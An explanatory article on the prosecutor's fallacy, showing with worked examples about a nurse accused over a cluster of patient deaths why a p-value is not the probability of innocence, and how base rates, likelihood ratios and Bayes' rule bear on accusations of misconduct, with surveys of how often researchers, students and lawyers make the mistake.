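# Reading a p-value as the probability of innocence, and what the mistake does to accusations of misconduct

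## What does a p-value say, and what do people think it says?

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a set of data fits a stated explanation. Researchers in fields such as medicine and psychology often use p-values to judge whether chance alone could easily have produced a result. Prosecutors have also cited them against nurses whose patients died unusually often, and committees have weighed them in cases of suspected research fraud and exam cheating. The explanation being tested in these cases is usually an innocent one, so a tiny p-value looks like strong proof of guilt. Many people go further and misread the p-value as the probability that the accused is innocent.

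### Eight deaths instead of two

Suppose an expert uses hospital records to calculate that 2 deaths would be expected among a nurse's patients over some period, but 8 patients die. To calculate a p-value, the expert starts by assuming that these patients faced the same risk as similar patients under other nurses, and that the 6 extra deaths were bad luck. Statisticians call the assumption behind a p-value the null hypothesis. In a misconduct case, it is usually that only chance was at work.

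The expert then needs to know how often chance would produce each possible number of deaths. A common tool for this is the Poisson model, which gives the probability of every possible count when events happen independently of one another at a known average rate. With an average of 2, the probability of exactly k deaths is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). The formula gives these values:

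| Deaths | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.135 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.0011 |

The last entry is the p-value, which is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. If 10,000 nurses had all done nothing wrong and their patients all faced the ordinary risk, with 2 deaths expected for each nurse, about 11 of the nurses would see 8 or more patients die.

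The definition of a p-value includes the words "or more" because the probability of one exact count is a poor measure of how surprising a result is. In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the handbook on scientific evidence for American judges, Kaye and Stern (2025) use the trial of Benjamin Spock, whose jury came from a panel of 350 people, only 102 of them women. A random draw from a population that is half female would produce 175 women on average, and the probability of drawing exactly 102 is about 1 in a quadrillion (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). But even exactly 175 women, the most likely result, would come up only about 4% of the time. Kaye and Stern therefore add up the probabilities of 102 women, 101, 100 and so on, which gives about 2 in a quadrillion. They then double the figure to include panels with an equally large surplus of women. The nurse's p-value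 counts only one direction, because a nurse would not be accused of misconduct for having too few deaths.

A p-value as small as 0.0011 is still evidence. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) explains that a small p-value can cast doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation. The result can depend heavily on those assumptions: if the right expected number of deaths for this nurse was 4 instead of 2, the p-value for 8 deaths would be about 0.05.

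### The question that listeners hear

A p-value is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is true. The probability of A given B is written P(A|B), and it can differ from P(B|A). Two tosses of a fair coin, an example that Kaye and Stern also use, show the difference. The four equally likely outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT. Given at least one head, three outcomes remain, so the probability of two heads is 1/3. Given two heads, the probability of at least one head is 1.

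*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report on suspicious deaths in hospitals that the Royal Statistical Society commissioned, makes the same point with plainer examples. A dog very probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs may well be a cow. Someone who grew up in Peru probably speaks Spanish, yet most Spanish speakers grew up somewhere else. Hardly anyone gets these wrong, because everyone knows that other animals have four legs and that people in other countries speak Spanish. Most people don't know how often deaths cluster around innocent nurses, so they have no such knowledge to alert them when they make the same mistake in a hospital case.

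Statisticians call this swap the transposed conditional. In a misconduct case it means taking the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence. For the nurse, the two questions look like this:

| | Question the expert answers | Question listeners hear |
|---|---|---|
| Takes for granted | The patients faced only the ordinary risk | Eight patients died |
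| Asks for the probability of | Eight or more deaths | Chance being the explanation |
| Answer | 0.0011 | Not known from these figures |

The listeners are asking for a posterior probability, which is the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Calculating it also requires a base rate, or prior probability, which is how probable misconduct was before considering the statistical evidence. People often estimate the base rate from how common misconduct is in a relevant group, such as hospital nurses. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for combining the base rate with the new evidence to get the posterior probability.

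A p-value cannot be the probability of innocence, because it stays the same whatever the other evidence shows. The nurse's p-value of 0.0011 depends on only two facts about the case, the 2 expected deaths and the 8 actual ones. It would be the same if a camera had filmed the nurse tampering with drips or if the camera had run all day and shown only ordinary care, although the nurse is much more likely to be innocent in the second case.

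Some statisticians would refuse to put a probability on a nurse's guilt. Frequentists treat a probability as the share of times something happens over many repetitions, and a nurse's guilt does not repeat, because the nurse either harmed patients or did not. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they can give one for guilt, though different people may start from different base rates. On either view, the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

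### Two false steps

Green and colleagues describe how people get from a p-value to a finding of guilt. An expert reports that so many deaths had a one-in-a-million probability of occurring by chance. Listeners conclude that there is one chance in a million that the deaths were a coincidence, and 999,999 chances in a million that they had some other cause. If misconduct is the only other cause that comes to mind, all 999,999 chances go to misconduct. This chain contains two separate mistakes, which in the nurse's case are:

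1. **From "unlikely if chance" to "chance is unlikely".** The expert's figure of 0.0011 for 8 or more deaths, assuming chance, becomes a probability of 0.11% that chance explains the deaths. This is the transposed conditional.
2. **From "not chance" to "misconduct".** The remaining 99.89% becomes the probability that the nurse harmed patients, although death rates can rise for reasons that involve neither luck nor crime.

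Someone could correct the first mistake, properly establish that chance did not produce the deaths, and still make the second by blaming the wrong cause.

The first step is tempting partly because the ordinary English phrasing is ambiguous. "The probability that this happened by chance" can mean the probability that chance would produce such a result, or the probability that chance did produce it. *The ASA Statement on p values* explicitly states that a p-value is not the second of these, the probability that random chance alone produced the data.

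Lawyers sometimes make the mistake explicitly, by subtracting the p-value from 1. Kaye and Stern cite *Giles v. Wyeth*, a 2007 lawsuit against a drug company, in which the plaintiff argued that a p-value of 0.15 represented "85% certainty". The same subtraction gives absurd results when the data are unremarkable. Suppose the nurse's patients had suffered exactly the 2 deaths that the expert expected. The probability of 2 or more deaths by chance is 0.59, and subtracting it from 1 would give a 41% probability that something other than chance was at work, which would put every nurse with an average record under suspicion.

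### Two other figures that courts hear

People make the same swap with other statistics, and two of them are easy to confuse with p-values.

One is the probability of a single specified event. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) illustrates it with a story attributed to the economist John Maynard Keynes. You are playing poker with the Archbishop of Canterbury, and on the first hand he deals himself a straight flush, five cards of one suit in sequence. Of the 2,598,960 possible hands, 36 count as straight flushes, so an honest dealer has about 1 chance in 72,000 of dealing himself one. Few people would conclude that there is only 1 chance in 72,000 that the Archbishop is honest.

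Like a p-value, the poker figure is the probability of the evidence if an innocent explanation is true. But it covers only the event itself, while a p-value also includes more extreme outcomes. For the nurse, the probability of exactly 8 deaths is 0.00086, and the p-value of 0.0011 adds the probability of 9 or more. The difference is small here, but Green and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of the actual evidence.

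The other figure is the random match probability, familiar from DNA cases. It is the probability that a person picked at random from some population would match a trace from the crime scene. Experts usually estimate it from how common the matching characteristics are in a sample of people. Unlike a p-value, it doesn't include "more extreme" results. The Royal Statistical Society cautions that it differs from the probability of finding another match somewhere in a whole population. The chance that a particular person wins the lottery is likewise far smaller than the chance that somebody does.

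The innocent explanation also differs. A random match probability is calculated on the assumption that someone other than the defendant left the trace, often in a case where nobody doubts that a crime took place. For the nurse's p-value, the assumption is that there was no crime. Green and colleagues point out that investigators of hospital deaths often have to establish whether anyone killed the patients before asking who did it.

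Figures can be transposed despite these differences. In *R v Doheny*, an English rape case, an expert put the chance of finding the combination of DNA and blood-group characteristics at about 1 in 40 million. The prosecution then asked how likely it was that the source was "anybody other than Alan Doheny", and the expert gave the same figure. The expert's calculation estimated how rare the characteristics were, so it could not support the second answer, which was about whether Doheny was the source. The Court of Appeal later allowed Doheny's appeal.

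### Where the term "prosecutor's fallacy" comes from

Lawyers usually call the transposed conditional the prosecutor's fallacy. The psychologist William Thompson and his co-author Edward Schumann were the first to use the term, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025). In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987), they took the name from a conversation in which an experienced deputy district attorney told one of them that the probability of guilt was 1 minus the frequency of the matching characteristic. If the defendant and the perpetrator shared a blood type found in 10% of people, he reasoned, an innocent defendant had a 10% chance of matching, so this defendant was 90% likely to be guilty.

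Thompson and Schumann illustrated the prosecutor's error with an example about briefcases. Suppose that every lawyer owns a briefcase and that one person in ten in the general population does. By the prosecutor's method, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. But lawyers are so heavily outnumbered that most briefcase owners are probably not lawyers. Thompson and Schumann call the share of people who own briefcases an incidence rate, and the share who are lawyers is the base rate. The prosecutor had used an incidence rate without a base rate.

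The name "prosecutor's fallacy" is a little unfair, because defence lawyers and expert witnesses transpose conditionals too. The Royal Statistical Society tells advocates to expect the error from either side. Thompson and Schumann also described an opposite mistake, the defense attorney's fallacy, which is to dismiss a match as irrelevant because thousands of other people would match.

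## How does the base rate change the probability of guilt?

The effect of a base rate is easiest to see with a medical test. Green and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects it in 90% of the people who have it. The test also has a false positive rate of 1%, which means that it wrongly flags 1 in every 100 people who are well. A patient tests positive. A well person would have had only a 1% chance of this result, so it is tempting to conclude that the patient is 99% likely to be ill. This is the transposed conditional again, and counting people shows how far off it is. Among a million people like this patient, the numbers are:

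| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Test positive | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Test negative | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Of the 10,890 people who test positive, only 900 are ill, or about 1 in 12. The share is this low because healthy people outnumber ill people by 999 to 1, so the 1% of healthy people who test positive are a much bigger group than the 90% of ill people who do. The test is still informative, because a positive result raises the probability of illness from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, and a negative result lowers it to about 1 in 9,900.

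### Bayes' rule from the same table

Bayes' rule is simplest when it uses odds, which compare the number of cases where something is true with the number where it is false. Before the test, the odds of illness are 1,000 to 999,000, or 1 to 999. A positive result keeps 90% of the ill and 1% of the well, so the odds become

(1,000 × 0.90) to (999,000 × 0.01)

which is 900 to 9,990, or about 1 to 11. The test has multiplied the original odds by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The same reasoning works for any evidence:

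**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In a misconduct case, that means the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty, divided by its probability if the accused is innocent. With G for guilt, I for innocence and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule is

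P(G|E) / P(I|E) = P(G) / P(I) × P(E|G) / P(E|I)

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of guilt, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Odds of a to b equal a probability of a / (a + b). For the patient, that is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or 8.3%.

### One killer among 100,000 nurses

The nurse whose patients suffered 8 deaths instead of the expected 2 had a p-value of 0.0011. Suppose that 100,000 nurses work under the same conditions, that exactly one of them is a killer, and that the killer is certain to have at least 8 deaths. About 110 of the 99,999 innocent nurses will also have at least 8 deaths by chance. A list of every nurse with at least 8 deaths would therefore have about 111 names, including the killer's. The probability that a given nurse on the list is guilty is about 0.9%, whereas reading the p-value as the probability of innocence would put it at 99.89%.

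The probability of guilt depends heavily on how many of the nurses are killers. If 100 of the 100,000 were killers, the list would contain 100 guilty nurses and about 110 innocent ones, so the probability of guilt would be 48%. With 10,000 killers it would be 99%. The p-value is 0.0011 in all three cases. Green and colleagues compare it to the false positive rate of the medical test, since both describe how often a result that suggests guilt or disease occurs among people who are innocent or healthy.

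### What a p-value leaves out of the likelihood ratio

Evidence that is improbable if a person is innocent incriminates them only if it is more probable if they are guilty. Green and colleagues mention a California couple who won two separate lotteries in one day. One estimate put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 26 trillion, yet nobody seriously claimed that it proved the lotteries were fixed. One reason is that millions of people play, so some of them will be remarkably lucky, and the couple came to public attention only because they won. Another is that a fix would not make this result very probable either, because a corrupt official could have chosen any of the millions of players and would have had good reason not to give the same couple two prizes on one day.

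In the nurse's case, we still need the probability of the deaths if the nurse is a killer, which depends on how often such a killer would kill. The table below shows three possibilities, each using the same Poisson model as before but with a higher average than the innocent nurse's 2 deaths.

| Average deaths under the killer | Likelihood ratio if we know only "8 or more deaths" | Likelihood ratio if we know "exactly 8 deaths" |
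|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 9 |
| 8 | 499 | 162 |
| 20 | 911 | 1.5 |

The likelihood ratio in the middle column has an upper limit. The probability of 8 or more deaths is the p-value if the nurse is innocent, and at most 1 if the nurse is guilty. So if we know only that the result fell somewhere in the tail, meaning the range of results at least as extreme as the one observed, the ratio cannot exceed 1/p, which is about 912 for this nurse. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to scientific experiments. If a researcher reports only that a result passed the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, the likelihood ratio is at most 20. If the prior odds of a real effect were below 1 to 20, there is still more likely to be no effect than a real one.

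The right-hand column is usually the relevant one, because investigators know how many patients died. For a killer who averages 20 deaths, the ratio falls from 911 to 1.5. Such a killer would almost certainly cause at least 8 deaths but very rarely exactly 8, so a count of exactly 8 does little to distinguish this killer from an innocent nurse with bad luck.

### A tighter limit on the evidence

Often nobody knows how many deaths a killer would cause. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) works out how strong the evidence could be when the exact p-value is known but the details of the rival explanation are not.

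The argument starts from how often different p-values occur over many tests. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so one between 0.04 and 0.05 turns up as often as one between 0.54 and 0.55. On a graph of how often each value occurs, this is a flat line at height 1. If the rival explanation is true, small p-values are more common, so the graph is high near 0 and slopes downwards. A simple family of such curves has height a × pᵃ⁻¹, where a is between 0 and 1, and smaller values of a push more of the p-values towards 0. The likelihood ratio for an observed p-value is the height of the curve at that point divided by the height of the flat line, which is 1, so the ratio equals the height of the curve.

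Nobody knows the right value of a, so Sellke and colleagues choose the one that makes the evidence against the null hypothesis look strongest. Calculus gives a = −1 / ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm, and putting this back into the formula for the curve gives

**largest likelihood ratio = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)**

Here are both limits for a few p-values:

| p-value | Limit if we know only the tail (1/p) | Sellke, Bayarri and Berger limit |
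|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 26,600 |

The formula has conditions:

- The p-value must be below 1/e, or about 0.37.
- The null hypothesis must be precise, such as "the risk was exactly the ordinary risk".
- The p-value must be accurate, so that under the null hypothesis a p-value below 0.05 really does occur 5% of the time, and likewise for every other value.
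- Under the rival explanation, p-values must crowd together more and more closely towards 0. In technical terms, among p-values below some cut-off, the share that are below half the cut-off must grow as the cut-off shrinks.

The last condition excludes rival explanations that fit the data unusually well. Sellke and colleagues show the difference this makes by simulating a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% of the drugs are ineffective, however strong the other drugs are, and the figure is typically closer to 50%. The formula gives a minimum of 29%. The share falls to 23% only when the effective drugs have exactly the strength that makes a p-value of 0.05 most likely.

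Bayarri and colleagues' reanalysis of an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand shows how the limits compare with a real likelihood ratio. Of about 8,200 people in each group, 74 became infected after a placebo and 51 after the vaccine, which gave a p-value of 0.02. The 1/p limit is 50, and the formula gives a limit of 4.7. Under the study team's assumptions about the vaccine's possible effects, the likelihood ratio was 4.0. The most favourable assumptions that Bayarri and colleagues considered reasonable raised it to 5.6, and no assumptions could raise it above 8.35. They explain that the ratio can exceed the formula's limit because the limit is not strict for one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, but that results tend to exceed it only slightly.

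The nurse's test is one-sided too, and it counts whole deaths, so the p-value can take only certain values between 0 and 1. The formula gives a limit of about 49, but the table above gives a ratio of 162 for a killer who averages 8 deaths. No other average in the Poisson model fits the evidence better, because this one was chosen to match the number of deaths. If a killer's average could equally well be anything from 2 to 20, the ratio drops to about 65, and if it could be anything from 2 to 30, the ratio drops to about 42. The formula is a reasonable guide when nobody can say in advance what a killer's record would look like, but an expert should not present it as a guarantee.

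### What one in a million can and cannot prove

Suppose an expert testifies to a p-value of one in a million, and the only possible explanations are chance and misconduct. The table gives the posterior probability of guilt for four priors, first with a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 and then with 26,600.

| Prior probability of guilt | Posterior with the 1/p limit | Posterior with the Sellke, Bayarri and Berger limit |
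|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99.9999% | 99.996% |
| 1/100 | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 1/10,000 | 99.0% | 72.7% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 50.0% | 2.6% |

Listeners who read the p-value as the probability of innocence would put the probability of guilt at 99.9999% in every row. They would be right only in the top row, and only if guilt was certain to produce the evidence. In effect, they assume that the accused is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before they hear any evidence.

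In the bottom row, the same testimony makes the probability of guilt at most 50%, and under the tighter limit the accused is probably innocent. The choice of limit could most easily affect a verdict in the row for 1 in 10,000, where a juror who needed to be 95% sure would convict with the first figure and acquit with the second.

### How rare are killer nurses?

These calculations need a base rate, and in a real case someone has to choose the group from which to estimate it. For an accused nurse, the group could be all nurses in the country, nurses on wards with very frail patients, or nurses whose colleagues have complained about them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the reference class problem. A wide group provides more data but ignores much of what is known about the individual, while a narrow group may contain too few known killers to estimate a rate.

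Dotto, Gill and Mortera (2022), in *Statistical Analyses in the case of an Italian nurse accused of murdering patients*, estimated a base rate for the case of Daniela Poggiali, a nurse whom Italian courts convicted and eventually acquitted. They found that Italy had convicted only one nurse of killing five or more patients in 50 years. The country had about 280,000 nurses in 2014, which over 50 years makes 14 million nurse-years, so they put the base rate at about 1 in 14 million per nurse per year. They also cite a rough estimate of 1 in 2 million for the developed world. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2022), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, trace a figure of 1 in 2 million per nurse per year to a catalogue of cases that A. R. W. Forrest published in 1995.

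Both estimates are uncertain. The Italian one is based on a single conviction, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 550 million to 1 in 2.5 million. The estimate also assumes that Italy had as many nurses throughout the 50 years as it did in 2014.

Undetected murders would make the true rate higher. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000, may have killed as many as 250 patients. Police first investigated him in 1998 but found too little evidence to charge him.

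Wrongful convictions have the opposite effect. Gill and colleagues point out that published lists of killer nurses for a time included Poggiali and the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, whom courts later acquitted. Some authors also list people who were suspected but never convicted. If courts convict nurses partly because of clusters of deaths, and researchers use those convictions to estimate how common killer nurses are, a mistake about clusters can distort the base rate.

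The base rate also depends on the period it covers. A yearly rate suits a question about deaths in one year, but not the question of whether a nurse has ever killed patients in a 40-year career. At 1 in 2 million per year, the probability over such a career would be about 1 in 50,000. If killers typically remain active for several years, more of them are active in any one year than start in that year.

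A p-value alone may be too weak to support a prosecution even if the base rate has been greatly underestimated. With a p-value of one in a million and a base rate of 1 in 2 million, the posterior probability of guilt is at most 33% under the 1/p limit and 1.3% under the tighter limit. If the base rate were a hundred times higher, at 1 in 20,000, these maximums would rise to 98% and 57%.

Researchers can also work backwards from the certainty they want to the p-value they need. Bayarri and colleagues describe how geneticists did this after too many reported links between genes and diseases failed to replicate. In 2007 Britain's Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 that a given link was real, and a 50% chance of detecting a real one. To reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a link, it needed a p-value threshold of 5 in 10 million, because (1/100,000) × (0.5/0.0000005)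 = 10. The consortium reported 21 links, and later studies replicated virtually all of them.

If a p-value were a court's only evidence, raising the probability of guilt from 1 in 2 million to 99% would take a likelihood ratio of about 198 million. The p-value would have to be about 1 in 198 million or smaller under the 1/p limit, and about 1 in 12.5 billion or smaller under the tighter limit.

### Is a suspect a random member of the group?

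One objection to using a base rate is that people do not come under suspicion at random. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, ask whether it is reasonable to treat a defendant as a random member of the general population, and how a prior probability of guilt fits with the presumption of innocence. If the police had good reasons to suspect this nurse, a base rate for all nurses would seem far too low.

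Whether the objection succeeds depends on what those reasons were. Suppose a hospital noticed the nurse only because of the 8 deaths. In the example with 100,000 nurses, all 111 nurses on the inspector's list are suspects for that reason, and 110 are innocent. Raising the prior because the nurse is a suspect, and then multiplying by the likelihood ratio for the deaths, counts the deaths twice.

Green and colleagues say that other evidence, such as that found against Shipman, can dramatically change the odds of guilt, and may make an overwhelming case when combined with the death rate. Police renewed their interest in Shipman after learning that someone had altered the wills of some of his former patients to leave him their assets. They then found evidence of lethal doses of sedatives and falsified medical records.

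Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds from one piece of evidence become the prior odds for the next. Suppose investigators discover that the nurse forged a patient's will, and that a killer would be 1,000 times more likely than an innocent nurse to have done so (an invented figure). The prior odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 1 to 100. If a killer would average 8 deaths, the cluster then multiplies the odds by 162, and the probability of guilt rises to about 62%. Without the forged will, the same cluster would give a probability of only 0.16%.

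The order in which the evidence is considered makes no difference to the result, but each new likelihood ratio has to take the earlier evidence into account. If colleagues tell the police that they distrust the nurse, and their distrust arose because so many patients died, their testimony largely repeats the evidence of the deaths. Gill and colleagues describe a similar problem in the de Berk case, where several medical experts called incidents suspicious because de Berk had been present at so many of them. Her presence therefore helped to determine which incidents were used as evidence against her.

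Green and colleagues also suggest a prior that respects the presumption of innocence. If the calculation includes all the evidence in the case, the prior should assume that nothing yet distinguishes the accused from any other potential suspect. Assuming innocence outright would set the prior probability of guilt to zero, and no evidence could then change it. Whether the law allows anyone to present a prior in court is a separate question.

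Failing to find evidence also changes the odds. Gill and colleagues built an imaginary example in which 1 nurse in a million is a serial killer, and in which a hospital has a 1% chance of some unnoticed change, such as a new supplier of baby milk, that could cause extra deaths. They assume that a killer almost always produces a cluster of deaths. An unnoticed change does so 1% of the time, and chance alone only once in 100,000. Investigators then look for hard evidence that the nurse murdered one particular patient. They would find it in 99% of cases with a killer, and in 0.1% of cases without one. Applied to 100 million nurses, these assumptions give roughly the following numbers:

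| | Killer | Unnoticed change | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 100 | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 |
| Have a cluster of deaths | 100 | 10,000 | 990 |
| Cluster, and hard evidence found | 99 | 10 | 1 |
| Cluster, but a search finds no hard evidence | 1 | 9,990 | 989 |

Based on the cluster alone, the probability that the nurse is a killer is 0.9%. Finding hard evidence raises it to 90%, while searching for hard evidence and finding none lowers it to about 1 in 11,000. Gill and colleagues stress that their figures are only illustrative, and real evidence is rarely this clear-cut. Still, an unsuccessful search should count in the nurse's favour, because a killer would probably have left something to find.

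### Comparing explanations without a base rate

Some statisticians prefer to avoid arguing about priors, so they compare only the probability of the evidence under guilt with its probability under innocence. Lee and Pawitan defend this approach with the example of a DNA match that would be certain if the defendant were guilty and would have a probability of 1 in 100 million if the defendant were innocent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100 million. They say "it is not a fallacy" for a prosecutor to use that ratio to argue that guilt explains the match far better than innocence does. The fallacy is to present the 1 in 100 million as the probability that the defendant is innocent.

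A likelihood ratio measures how far the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and calculating it does not require a base rate. Two jurors could start with priors of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million and still agree that 8 deaths are 162 times more probable if the nurse is a killer who averages 8 than if the nurse is innocent. An expert could give them that figure without judging which prior was better.

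But the ratio alone is not enough to tell whether the accused is probably guilty. In the disease example, a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of illness, yet about 11 out of 12 people who test positive are well. Lee and Pawitan accept, when discussing a different puzzle, that using probabilities leads to fewer errors if a person has been selected at random from a known population, but they think likelihoods are more appropriate when nobody knows how the person was selected. A hospital that monitors the death rates of all its nurses is close to the first situation, since every nurse goes through the same check and the innocent ones far outnumber any killers.

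A comparison of likelihoods also favours explanations designed to fit the evidence. The theory that the nurse was determined to bring the number of deaths to exactly 8 makes 8 deaths certain, so its likelihood ratio against chance is about 1,160, compared with 162 for the theory of a killer who averages 8. Almost nobody would believe it, because they would give such a strange plan a very low prior probability, even if they never wrote it down as a number.

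The probability of guilt also depends on which explanations are compared. In Gill and colleagues' imaginary hospital, the cluster of deaths is about 100,000 times more probable with a killer than with chance alone, but only about 100 times more probable with a killer than with an unnoticed change. An expert who reported only the comparison with chance would give the court a correct figure, but the nurse would still be 99% likely to be innocent on the evidence of the cluster.

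## How common is the mistake among researchers, students and lawyers?

Researchers have tested how people read p-values and match statistics since the 1980s and have found the transposed conditional in every group they studied. In the main surveys of academics and students, the share who wrongly agreed that a p-value gives the probability of the null hypothesis ranged from about a sixth to three-fifths, depending on the group. More than 80% of Dutch judges and defence lawyers made the equivalent mistake about forensic reports. Mock jurors who had to estimate a probability of guilt made the mistake much less often, so the figures depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

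The American Statistical Association warned against this mistake in its 2016 statement on p-values. The second of the statement's six principles is that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis under study is true.

### Academics and students

Michael Oakes published the best-known questionnaire in 1986. He described an experiment that compared a treated group with an untreated one, 20 people in each, and produced a p-value of 0.01. Seventy academic psychologists in Britain then marked six statements about this result as true or false. All six were false, but 97% of the psychologists marked at least one as true.

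Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, put the same statements to 113 people at six German universities. They questioned 44 psychology students who had passed a statistics course, 39 psychology lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics, and 30 people who did teach it. They warned everyone that several or none of the statements might be correct. Even so, all of the students, 90% of the lecturers and 80% of the statistics teachers accepted at least one. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, set the German answers beside the British ones:

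| Statement (all false) | German students | German lecturers | German statistics teachers | British psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is absolutely disproved | 34% | 15% | 10% | 1% |
| You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32% | 26% | 17% | 36% |
| The experimental hypothesis is absolutely proved | 20% | 13% | 10% | 6% |
| You can work out the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 59% | 33% | 33% | 66% |
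| If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that you are wrong | 68% | 67% | 73% | 86% |
| Repeats would give a significant result 99% of the time | 41% | 49% | 37% | 60% |

Between 17% and 36% of each group accepted the second statement, which matters most for accusations. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents just 5 of the 30 statistics teachers. The much higher totals of 80% to 100% include other errors, such as treating a significant result (one with a p-value below the chosen threshold) as absolute proof.

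The fourth statement also transposes the conditional. The experimental hypothesis was only that the groups differed, so its probability would be 1 minus the probability of the null hypothesis, and anyone who knew one would know the other. Yet 59% of the students accepted the fourth statement and only 32% the second, so at least 27% gave inconsistent answers.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that the fifth statement makes the same claim, since rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake only if that hypothesis is true. If so, most of the statistics teachers transposed the conditional. But some may have been thinking of the false positive rate, which researchers set in advance when they choose a threshold, so the answers to the second statement are better evidence.

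Researchers and students outside psychology make the mistake too. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, surveyed 1,479 researchers and students from many fields in China. About half of them read about an experiment with a p-value of 0.008, and 51% of this group agreed that the experiment had revealed the probability that the null hypothesis was true. The share was 59% in psychology, 52% in medicine and 62% in engineering and agronomy. Mathematics and statistics had the lowest share, at 32%.

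The Chinese sample was self-selected, and almost two-thirds of those who started the questionnaire did not finish it. Some of the rest may have been guessing, because random answers to a true-or-false question would also produce a figure of about 50%. In the same group, 53% agreed that the experiment had "absolutely disproved" the null hypothesis, a claim that only 1% of Oakes's psychologists had accepted. But few respondents seem to have thought they were guessing, since their average confidence was above 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 for every statement.

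### Mock jurors and the defense attorney's fallacy

Thompson and Schumann tested 144 undergraduates for the prosecutor's fallacy. The students read about a masked man robbing a liquor store. Police had stopped a nearby suspect whose height, weight and clothing fitted the description, and had found the mask and the money in a trash can. On this evidence, the students put the probability of guilt at 25% on average. They then learned that the suspect's hair matched a hair from the mask, and that 2% of people had hair that would match.

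Half of the students read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Thompson and Schumann counted a final estimate of exactly 98% as the prosecutor's fallacy. They counted an unchanged estimate as the defense attorney's fallacy, since it gave the match no weight.

| | Chance of a match if innocent | Percentage and number of people |
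|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's fallacy | 22% | 4% |
| Defense attorney's fallacy | 8% | 17% |
| Average final estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

Stating the evidence as a count of people cut the prosecutor's fallacy by about four-fifths. It may also have encouraged the opposite error, but that difference was only marginally significant. It did not make the students' estimates more accurate overall. If they had applied Bayes' rule to their own starting estimates, their final estimates would have averaged 93%. Both groups therefore gave the match too little weight, and the group that saw the count was further off.

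One possible reason is that the count was incomplete. The students learned how many people in the city would match, but not how few of those people would have been near the store in the right clothes. A full count would show how many guilty and how many innocent people match, much as the table did for the medical test. The experiment did not test such a count.

A second experiment showed how persuasive the defense attorney's fallacy can be. In this story, a murder victim had wounded the killer with a knife, and the killer's blood was of a type found in 1 person in 100. A detective noticed that one of the victim's neighbours was wearing a bandage and put the probability of his guilt at 10%. The detective then learned that the neighbour had the rare blood type. Seventy-three students read two arguments about this match:

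- **Prosecution:** There is only a 1% chance that the blood came from someone else, so the suspect is 99% likely to be guilty.
- **Defence:** About 2,000 people in this city of 200,000 have the same blood type, so the match has little relevance.

Both arguments are wrong, but only 22% of the students recognised this. Of the students, 29% thought the prosecution's argument was correct and 68% thought the defence's was. After each argument, the students said what the detective should now believe. Only 3 of the 73 ever answered 99%, and 48 said at least once that the detective should not change the estimate.

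The correct answer is about 92%. Of 1,000 suspects who each have a 10% probability of guilt, we would expect 100 to be guilty. All 100 would match, along with about 9 of the 900 innocent suspects, so 100 of the 109 matching suspects would be guilty. The defence treats the neighbour as no more suspicious than the other 2,000 people with his blood type, although hardly any of them live near the victim and have a fresh wound.

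Someone could make the same mistake in the example with one killer among 100,000 nurses by dismissing a nurse's 8 deaths as evidence because about 110 innocent nurses would have as many. The deaths are far too little evidence for a conviction, but they make guilt about 900 times more probable.

### Judges, defence lawyers and forensic experts

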